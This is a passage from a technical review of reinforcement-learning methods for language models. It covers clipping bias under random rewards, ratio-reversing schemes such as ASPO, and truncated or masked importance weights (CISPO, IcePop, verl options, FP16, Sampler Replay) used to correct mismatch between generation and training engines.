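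They also ran a more controlled test with true rewards. After one update to Qwen2.5-3B, they copied the model and the optimizer's state, then made the next update with neither limit, only the lower limit, only the upper limit, or both. Adding the lower limit raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, while adding the upper limit lowered it by about 0.0015. Because all four updates used the same data in the same order, this is the best direct evidence that each limit has the predicted effect in a real language model.

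Longer runs with true rewards on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave these averages over four mathematics tests:

| Clipping | Solved at least once in 32 tries | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both limits at 20% | 53.5% | 38.0% |
| No lower limit | 50.2% | 35.6% |
| No upper limit | 58.5% | 38.2% |

Removing the upper clipping limit helped the model solve more problems when it had repeated attempts, but hardly changed its average accuracy. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises this limit rather than removing it. Across 15 other combinations of limits on a 3-billion-parameter model, the model tended to solve more problems in 32 tries when entropy was higher, but entropy had no clear relation to average accuracy.

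### The dispute over a useful signal

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, accept that clipping reduces entropy under random rewards but deny that the model learns anything useful from the bias clipping introduces. They compare the average absolute size of the unclipped surrogate objective for one response with that of the correction from upper clipping. At settings close to those of Shao and colleagues, with 0.1% of tokens clipped, the unclipped surrogate is at least 17 times as large as the correction.

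That comparison doesn't show that the clipping bias is negligible. Under random rewards, the unclipped gradient is pure noise and partly cancels over many updates, while the clipping bias can keep pointing in the same direction. A constant bias one-seventeenth the size of the noise would match the accumulated noise after about 300 independent updates. The bound also limits only the change in the objective's value, not the change in its gradient. When a token has a ratio of 1.21, clipping changes its term in the objective by 0.01 but removes that term's entire gradient.

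The bound also depends heavily on its assumption that the policy gives every token a probability of at least one in a million. If the minimum is instead one in ten million, the guaranteed factor falls from 17 to below 0.01, and the bound becomes uninformative.

The training runs are a stronger challenge. Chen and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with random rewards and found that accuracy could decline with clipping and often improved without it. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared algorithms with and without clipping, again on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

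| Experiment | With PPO clipping | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | Accuracy rose consistently | No average gain; some runs varied widely |
| Oertell, Zhan and colleagues | GRPO and PPO moved accuracy considerably, and GRPO's direction depended on the seed | RLOO and REBEL stayed flat |
| Chen and colleagues | Accuracy could decline; entropy fell | Accuracy often rose; entropy rose |

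RLOO is a plain policy gradient that uses the average reward of the other responses as its baseline, while REBEL fits reward differences by regression. Oertell and colleagues also tested a problem with two choices that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted toward the choice that was initially more likely, while the plain policy gradient did not. This supports the claim that GRPO favors likely choices, in a setting where prompts and memorized tests can't complicate the result.

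The experiments' results differ much more on accuracy than on whether clipping concentrates the model's output distribution. In the runs by Shao and colleagues, the average token probability rose with clipping and stayed about level without it, which fits the lower entropy that Chen and colleagues measured. Whether this concentration improves accuracy depends on whether the model's most probable answers are correct.

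*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026), a follow-up, reports that the effect of random rewards also depends on the training prompts. Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on mathematics prompts. When trained the same way on prompts from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, it improved little on MATH and declined on AMC, another mathematics test. GRPO's bias is therefore not enough to predict the result of training with random rewards.

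Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how many responses in a group are correct. If $n$ of $G$ responses are correct, true rewards give the correct ones a total centered reward of $n(G-n)/G$. They define damage as the amount lost by using random rewards, and show that its mean equals that total and its variance is a quarter of the mean. In a group of 16, the mean damage is 4 when 8 responses are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. They argue that damage is smaller for stronger models, which are therefore more likely to improve.

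The smaller variance can explain why stronger models have steadier accuracy curves. But the mean damage equals the entire signal from true rewards at every value of $n$, so random rewards still give correct responses no advantage on average. The mean and variance are also the same with 4 correct responses as with 12. A further theorem separates the damage from wrongly rewarded responses from the damage from wrongly unrewarded ones. Wrongly rewarded responses account for less of the damage in stronger models, but this doesn't create an average push toward correct answers either.

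In their experiments, gains weren't limited to Qwen2.5-Math. A Llama model trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 improved with clipping. Without clipping, its score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when it trained on harder problems from past AIME competitions. These results fit their view that stronger models benefit more, though the damage calculation doesn't explain why.

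### Reversing the ratio

Clipping may not be the only part of GRPO that favors some tokens over others. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* that the likelihood ratio itself does this. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so within the clipping limits, token weights differ only because of the ratio. In a good response, a token whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1 gets a weight of 1/9, while a token that has become more likely gets a weight above 1. They argue that the token that has become less likely needs the larger update.

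The ASPO method replaces the ratio $u$ with $1/u$ when the advantage is positive. A token whose probability has fallen to one ninth of its old value then has a weight of 9, subject to a cap that limits the weight without removing the token's gradient. Tokens whose ratios exceed PPO's upper limit still get no gradient, and tokens with negative advantages keep their ordinary ratios.

The small weight is correct for estimating the true gradient, because the old policy chose that token nine times as often as the current policy would. The ratio is larger for tokens that have become more likely, which aren't necessarily the most likely ones. For example, a token with a probability of 0.9 under both policies has a ratio of 1. ASPO changes the target by design. For positive advantages, the earlier integration rule gives a surrogate of $2-1/u$ when $u$ is below the upper limit and the cap does not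 apply. This surrogate severely penalizes letting a good token become unlikely.

This change would have a measurable effect under random rewards even inside PPO's clipping limits. A token's average gradient contribution there would be $a\,(1/u-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which pulls its probability back toward the sampling policy whenever $u$ differs from 1. PPO has no such bias there. This pull may be part of why ASPO preserves entropy, but Wang and colleagues tested ASPO only with true rewards.

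ASPO improved the average over six mathematics benchmarks by 2.4 to 5.8 points over GRPO on four models, and improved code results by 2.9 and 4.2 points on the two models tested on code. In a separate comparison on Qwen3-4B, setting every ratio to 1 gave about the same final accuracy as GRPO, and entropy declined more slowly. Replacing each ratio in a good response with that response's average ratio improved accuracy. This replacement test isolates the effect of variation between tokens better than the full ASPO comparison, which also changes how extreme weights are capped.

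### From coin flips to preferences

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious rewards, such as random ones, as a diagnostic control. Random rewards can show that an algorithm's bias changes a model even when the rewards carry no information, and how much of a benchmark gain may not require real rewards. But they can't be used to measure how much the same bias matters when rewards are informative, because clipping then also removes useful gradients. In Park and colleagues' runs, clipping with only a lower limit increased entropy under random rewards but decreased it under true rewards.

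Preference training may include both situations, since a reward model may clearly separate the responses to one prompt but score those to another almost equally, with differences that are mostly noise. GRPO's division by the standard deviation then magnifies that noise, as it does a tiny KL penalty, so the second prompt resembles a random-reward experiment. If so, clipping would strengthen the model's existing habits most on prompts where the preference data give the least information about which response is better. None of these experiments tests this prediction.

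DPO needs a different version of the experiment because it has no PPO clipping. With random labels, its average gradient is zero only when the two responses have equal scores, so training should pull the margin between their scores toward zero for every pair. A weight that depends on the label would pull the margin toward a different value, such as 0.69 in the earlier example with separate caps for preferred and rejected responses. With enough random labels per pair, the experiment would directly test for bias in a weighted preference loss.

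## Truncation in large training systems

Truncated ratios became common in large training systems mainly as a fix for engine mismatch. Nearly all published tests use mathematics, code or puzzles with checkable answers, and they usually compare whole training runs rather than gradients.

### Two engines, one set of weights

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared token probabilities from the generation engine vLLM and the training engine FSDP, using identical weights. For some tokens, vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP gave 0. Patching vLLM to report the probabilities it actually sampled from, and to compute its last layer more precisely, narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a later lecture, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), they add that the largest gaps grow when responses are longer and when the two engines split the model across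 processors differently.

Their remedy, truncated importance sampling, uses two separate ratios. Write $\mu$ for the old weights run by the generation engine and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the same weights run by the training engine. Each token's PPO gradient gets a capped weight:

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu},\,c\Big)\;\nabla\min\big(r_tA,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A\big),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}.$$

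The first ratio corrects for the engines, while $r_t$ measures how far the updates have moved the policy.

Using a single ratio, $\pi_\theta/\mu$, inside PPO clipping would be simpler, but engine mismatch can then trigger clipping before the policy has changed. If the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the training engine gives it 0.6, the ratio starts at 1.5. PPO removes the token's gradient if the advantage is positive, whereas truncation at 2 keeps it with a weight of 1.5. In a test on GSM8K with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, only the truncated version worked consistently, while the single ratio, an uncapped engine ratio, and a version that ignored the generation engine's probabilities all failed.

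The benefit depended on the size of the mismatch. Truncation improved a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on competition mathematics. It did not reliably help a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose engines disagreed less, but it did no harm.

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2025) then deliberately widened the mismatch by generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with BF16, a 16-bit format. They did this because generation took about 70% of the training time in the 32-billion-parameter setup. Accuracy fell without truncation. With truncation, 8-bit generation matched the accuracy of BF16 generation with truncation and exceeded that of BF16 generation without it. NVIDIA reports a similar match with BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model, and *FP8-RL* (2026) adopts the same token-level correction.

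### CISPO and IcePop

The developer MiniMax truncates the other ratio, the one that changes as the policy learns. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) introduces CISPO (Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization), which replaces PPO clipping with a capped, detached weight on each token:

$$\min\Big(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}},\,c\Big)\,A\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta.$$

MiniMax's rule follows the truncated surrogate $\varphi_c$ derived earlier, applied token by token. Good tokens therefore keep their gradients past PPO's upper clipping limit, while bad tokens that have become much more likely get a smaller weight than under PPO. MiniMax acknowledges that the cap biases the gradient slightly, but values the rule because it keeps every token's contribution in long responses.

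On competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's accuracy in half the training steps. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison from outside MiniMax. Given 256 tries per problem, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 64.1% of mathematics problems at least once when trained with GRPO, 69.3% with DAPO and 73.2% with CISPO. This order matches how freely each method lets the probability of good tokens rise, and it agrees with the finding by Park and colleagues that removing PPO's upper limit helps with repeated attempts. According to *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026), Khatri and colleagues also found that CISPO performed best in the long run among recent algorithms.

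MiniMax first trained on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, then gradually mixed in general tasks. These included open-ended requests, for which a reward model compared each response with a reference answer and scored it −1, 0 or 1. MiniMax therefore also used CISPO with preference-style rewards, but compared it with DAPO only on mathematics.

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) keeps CISPO for the company's next models, with different upper and lower limits on the ratio. It also treats each step of an agent's work as a separate training sample, so the system can shorten or rewrite the history between steps.

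IcePop is a masking rule for engine mismatch. It leaves a ratio unchanged inside a range such as 0.5 to 5 and sets the weight to zero outside it. A token with a ratio of 4 keeps its full weight, which truncation at 2 would halve. Tokens with ratios of 6 and 0.4 both get zero weight, although truncation would leave the ratio of 0.4 unchanged. Yu and colleagues tested this range in the comparison described earlier, where masking came close to their Calibrated Importance Sampling.

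### What verl caps and rejects

The open-source training library verl offers most of these rules as settings. Li (2025), in *Rollout Correction*, separates weights, which scale a gradient, from rejection, which removes tokens or responses from the batch. Weights can use the token-level or the response-level ratio. They are capped at 2 by default and have no lower limit. Rejection is off by default and can be based on a single token, the product of a response's ratios, their geometric mean or the worst token.

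Two other libraries have similar settings. XTuner lets users truncate or mask at the token level, at the response level or by geometric mean. Swift can drop responses that have drifted past a threshold, but only those with negative advantages.

| System | Rule | Level | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MiniMax-M1* | Capped, detached weight | Token | Tuned upper limit, no lower limit |
| *The MiniMax-M2 Series* | Capped, detached weight | Token | Separate upper and lower limits |
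| verl, truncation | Capped weight | Token | Default 2, typically 1.5 to 5 |
| verl, truncation | Capped weight | Response | Default 2, typically 2 to 10 |
| verl, IcePop | Zero weight outside a range | Token or response | For example, 0.5 to 5 |
| verl, rejection by product | Response removed | Response | For example, 0.5 to 2 |
| verl, rejection by geometric mean | Response removed | Response | Typically 0.999 to 1.001 |
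| Swift | Response removed if its advantage is negative | Response | Chosen by the user, off by default |

The two response-level rejection rules favor different response lengths, so changing the rule also changes which lengths the model learns from. A 100-token response with a response-level ratio of 1.2 passes the product test but fails the geometric one, because its average token ratio is 1.0018. A 10,000-token response with a response-level ratio of 1,000 fails the product test but passes the geometric one.

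Some options have the side effect of rescaling tokens' contributions to the gradient. An optional step divides the capped weights by their batch average, so the effective cap varies from batch to batch. If the cap is 2 and the average is 0.8, for example, the largest weight becomes 2.5. IcePop leaves masked tokens in the batch's token count, while rejection removes rejected tokens from it. If the loss is averaged over the tokens that remain, rejecting 10% of the batch's tokens gives each remaining token about 11% more influence.

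Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, repeats the preference described earlier for response-level weights when the mismatch is large. The usage guide describes the response-level setting as unbiased, but its example caps the ratio at 2, which introduces bias. The guide also recommends the single-ratio mode because it saves a pass through the model, but that arrangement failed in the GSM8K test by Yao and colleagues.

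### Making the engines agree

If the training and inference engines gave the same probabilities, there would be nothing to truncate. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute the mismatch to BF16's coarse rounding. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 covers a much smaller range of magnitudes, but pretraining has already set the range a model needs, and standard software rescales gradients that would otherwise round to zero. Switching to FP16 made the mismatch in response-level log-ratios about 24 times smaller.

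The test used 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20% to 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should approach 100% on them. With BF16, GRPO peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before collapsing. Token-level truncation raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. Masking responses with a ratio above 3 kept training stable but slow, and accuracy peaked at 95%.

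FP16 reached 99%, and it scored 39% on the AIME 2024 competition, compared with 34% for response-level masking in BF16. With FP16, a policy gradient with the exact, uncapped response-level ratio beat every correction tested in BF16, and the differences between algorithms nearly disappeared. These results are the strongest argument against truncation as a permanent solution, since smaller ratios reduce both the bias from capping and the variance without it. FP16 also made training more stable in a mixture-of-experts model and sped up learning in a 14-billion-parameter model.

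They add that correcting the gradient still optimizes the policy that the training engine computes, while users get the one that the generation engine computes. FP16 reduces the difference between the two. They acknowledge that very large models may exceed FP16's range and that developers may want even lower precision for speed.

Agreement between the generation and training engines may matter more than numerical precision. LMSYS's *Towards Blackwell-Native 8-bit and 4-bit RL* (2026) tested five setups that coordinate low-precision formats across the two engines, and their reward curves closely overlapped with BF16's. By contrast, when Anyscale switched on 8-bit arithmetic separately in each engine, training became unstable within 70 steps. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) makes the two engines' probabilities identical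 bit for bit, as VeXact does. On GSM8K, this gave faster learning and higher rewards than ordinary BF16.

### Smaller steps and adaptive weights

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, dispute that the mismatch is a fixed property of the software. In their training runs on mathematics, it grew along with gradient noise, and cutting the learning rate from one millionth to one ten-millionth kept it small. They suspect that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding errors have more effect.

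A low learning rate from the start would needlessly slow the early phase, when training is still stable. The schedule therefore keeps the initial rate until response length surges from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or 4,000, a warning sign that appears near step 100. It then halves the rate at a fixed interval, 1.8 times the number of steps before the surge, until the rate reaches a tenth of its initial value. This stabilized models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and raised their best validation accuracy. The number of passes through the dataset would have been a poor guide for when to lower the rate, because training on a quarter of the data delayed the collapse instead of hastening it.

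The choice of signal fits the earlier bias bound, which grows with the square of response length. However, a lower learning rate doesn't change the average gradient at given weights. It reduces the effect of noise and may keep the weights where the engines agree, but any remaining bias still adds up over many small steps.

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AIS*, vary the correction instead. They found that 8-bit generation lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on AIME 2025 by 6.63%, and they argue that no fixed cap suits the whole of training. Their token weight is

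$$1+\alpha\,\big(\min(\rho,c)-1\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the engine ratio and the software sets $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 for each batch. At $\alpha=0$ there is no correction, and at $\alpha=1$ there is ordinary truncation. If the uncorrected gradient has a bias of size $b$ and the corrected one has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean squared error is $(1-\alpha)^2b^2+\alpha^2\sigma^2$, which is smallest at

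$$\alpha^*=\frac{b^2}{b^2+\sigma^2}.$$

Neither quantity can be observed during training, so the rule for $\alpha$ uses simple statistics instead. It raises $\alpha$ as the engines disagree more and lowers it when a few weights dominate the batch or amplify the noise. With this rule, 8-bit generation matched BF16 on most tasks and ran 1.5 to 2.76 times as fast.

The formula for $\alpha^*$ treats the corrected gradient as unbiased, although capping the weights can bias it. The measure of uneven weights also uses the capped weights, so if every ratio exceeded the cap, all the weights would be equal and the measure would indicate perfect reliability, even though the weights no longer corrected anything. *QuRL* (2026), another method for low-precision generation, adapts PPO's clipping range to the gap between the engines instead of adapting the weight.

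### Dropping the ratio

*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* separates the ratio's two functions in GRPO, which are weighting each gradient and determining when to clip it. The experiments trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with two updates per batch. Setting the weight to 1 while keeping the clipping barely affected stability, but removing the clipping made training unstable. A variant that doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation stayed stable for 300 steps even without clipping.

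The proposed replacement, LGPO, does not require old probabilities. It drops every response whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86 under the current policy. The reasoning is that shifting a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the policy by a KL divergence of at least about $\delta^2/(2p(1-p))$, so the same shift produces about 25 times as much divergence at $p=0.99$ as at $p=0.5$.

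LGPO cut training time by about 18% and scored slightly higher than GRPO on average across four mathematics tests (26.0% vs. 25.5% with one model and 34.0% vs. 33.0% with another). With LGPO, the second model scored 5.8 points higher than with GRPO on AIME 2024, a difference of fewer than two of the test's 30 problems, and 3.2 points lower on OlympiadBench.

The paper acknowledges that dropping the weight biases the gradient and claims only that this doesn't harm stability when each batch is used for only a few updates. The gate adds another bias because it removes confident responses whether they are right or wrong. Ratio-Free Policy Optimization also omits the ratio, but its mask depends on how much a token's probability has changed, so a confident token whose probability hasn't changed keeps its gradient.

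### Training the policy that generates

All these corrections aim at the policy that the training engine computes. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026), in *Sampler Replay*, choose the sampling policy instead, since developers care about the model that will actually generate text. Its gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R(y)\,\nabla\log\mu(y)\big].$$

Estimating the gradient for the sampling policy $\mu$ requires no likelihood ratio, because the samples already come from $\mu$. But generation engines can't compute $\nabla\log\mu$, so the training engine has to supply $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ instead, which gives exactly the uncorrected gradient. This estimate is biased for both policies because it combines samples from $\mu$ with scores from $\pi_\theta$.

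Sampler Replay improves the scores. During generation, the software records the model's internal activations, its logits and, in mixture-of-experts models, which experts it used. The training engine uses these values in its forward pass but backpropagates through its own operations. Replaying only the logits is equivalent to Marek and Ryabinin's Score Centering.

In the earlier two-response example with a constant reward, the sampling policy produced A 60% of the time and the uncorrected gradient averaged 0.1. With replayed output scores, A's score becomes $1-0.6=0.4$ and B's becomes $-0.6$. The average is then $0.6\times0.4-0.4\times0.6=0$, without an importance ratio.

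In tests with three random seeds and low-precision generation, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the puzzle game Sokoban solved 55.9% of validation puzzles with Sampler Replay and 45.6% with Score Centering. The Sampler Replay result used an extra rule that gives tokens less weight when the engines' activations differ. Without that rule, Sampler Replay did worse than Score Centering in one mathematics setting and was unstable in a 30-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, Sampler Replay with the rule only matched Score Centering's final reward and took longer to reach it.

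Adding truncated ratios to Score Centering helped on one small puzzle task but slowed or stalled learning in the larger tests. This is possibly because both methods correct the same drift. In the two-response example, multiplying the centered scores by the exact ratios, $5/6$ and $5/4$, gives an average gradient of −0.1, which is as large as the original error but in the opposite direction.

The sampling policy is a sensible target when developers will deploy the same low-precision engine that generated the training text. It makes less sense when the sampler is an outdated copy of the model, because nobody intends to deploy that copy.

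### Stability, bias and confounded runs

A biased method can still be stable. In the three-response example with a fixed sampling policy, training with a cap of 2 settles at an average reward of 0.70, while exact weighting reaches 1. Both reward curves would rise and then level off, so a reader could not tell from the capped run's curve alone that a higher reward was possible.

Training can also be less stable without truncation than with it. With one update per batch, GRPO's ratios are all 1 and clipping has no effect, so GRPO follows the plain policy gradient apart from engine mismatch and the scaling of advantages. In the LGPO experiments, GRPO collapsed in this setting, while LGPO remained stable even though it deliberately discards part of the gradient. The collapse could have come from noise, overly large steps or engine mismatch, which the recomputed ratios don't measure.

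Training logs contain one direct sign of truncation's effect, the average capped weight. Exact ratios average 1 under the sampling policy, so the average capped weight is 1 minus the probability mass that the cap removes. It is easy to estimate because no single weight can be very large. In Anyscale's unstable run, the average ratio stayed near 0.75. If those ratios were capped, the cap was removing about a quarter of the trained policy's probability at a typical token. If they weren't, the batches were missing tokens with large ratios or the logged probabilities were wrong. The average does not measure the bias from shifts in the earlier text, which token-level weights ignore, so that bias can be present even when the average is near 1.

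Reports on finished models rarely isolate the effect of one truncation rule. Besides adopting CISPO, MiniMax raised the precision of M1's output layer to 32 bits, because the mismatch between the training and inference engines had stopped rewards from growing. It also changed the optimizer's settings and halted generation after 3,000 consecutive tokens with probabilities above 0.99. When long responses later became garbled, it changed how the loss averages over tokens and lowered both the gradient clipping threshold and CISPO's cap. M1's success therefore doesn't show how much the capped weight contributed.

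Even direct comparisons of the same rules can disagree:

| | Qi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.5 billion parameters, already trained to reason | 4 billion parameters, base model |
| Training problems | 1,460, all partly solvable | About 13,000 |
| Token-level truncation | Collapsed | Didn't collapse |
| Response-level corrections | Masking was stable | Collapsed |

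Each result may be correct for its own setup, since the models, data and response lengths differ. The 8-bit experiments by Liu and colleagues are better designed because they test both corrections with each of two generation formats, which shows the effect of truncation at two levels of mismatch. But they still compare accuracy, which can improve because truncation reduced noise, even if the gradient remained biased.
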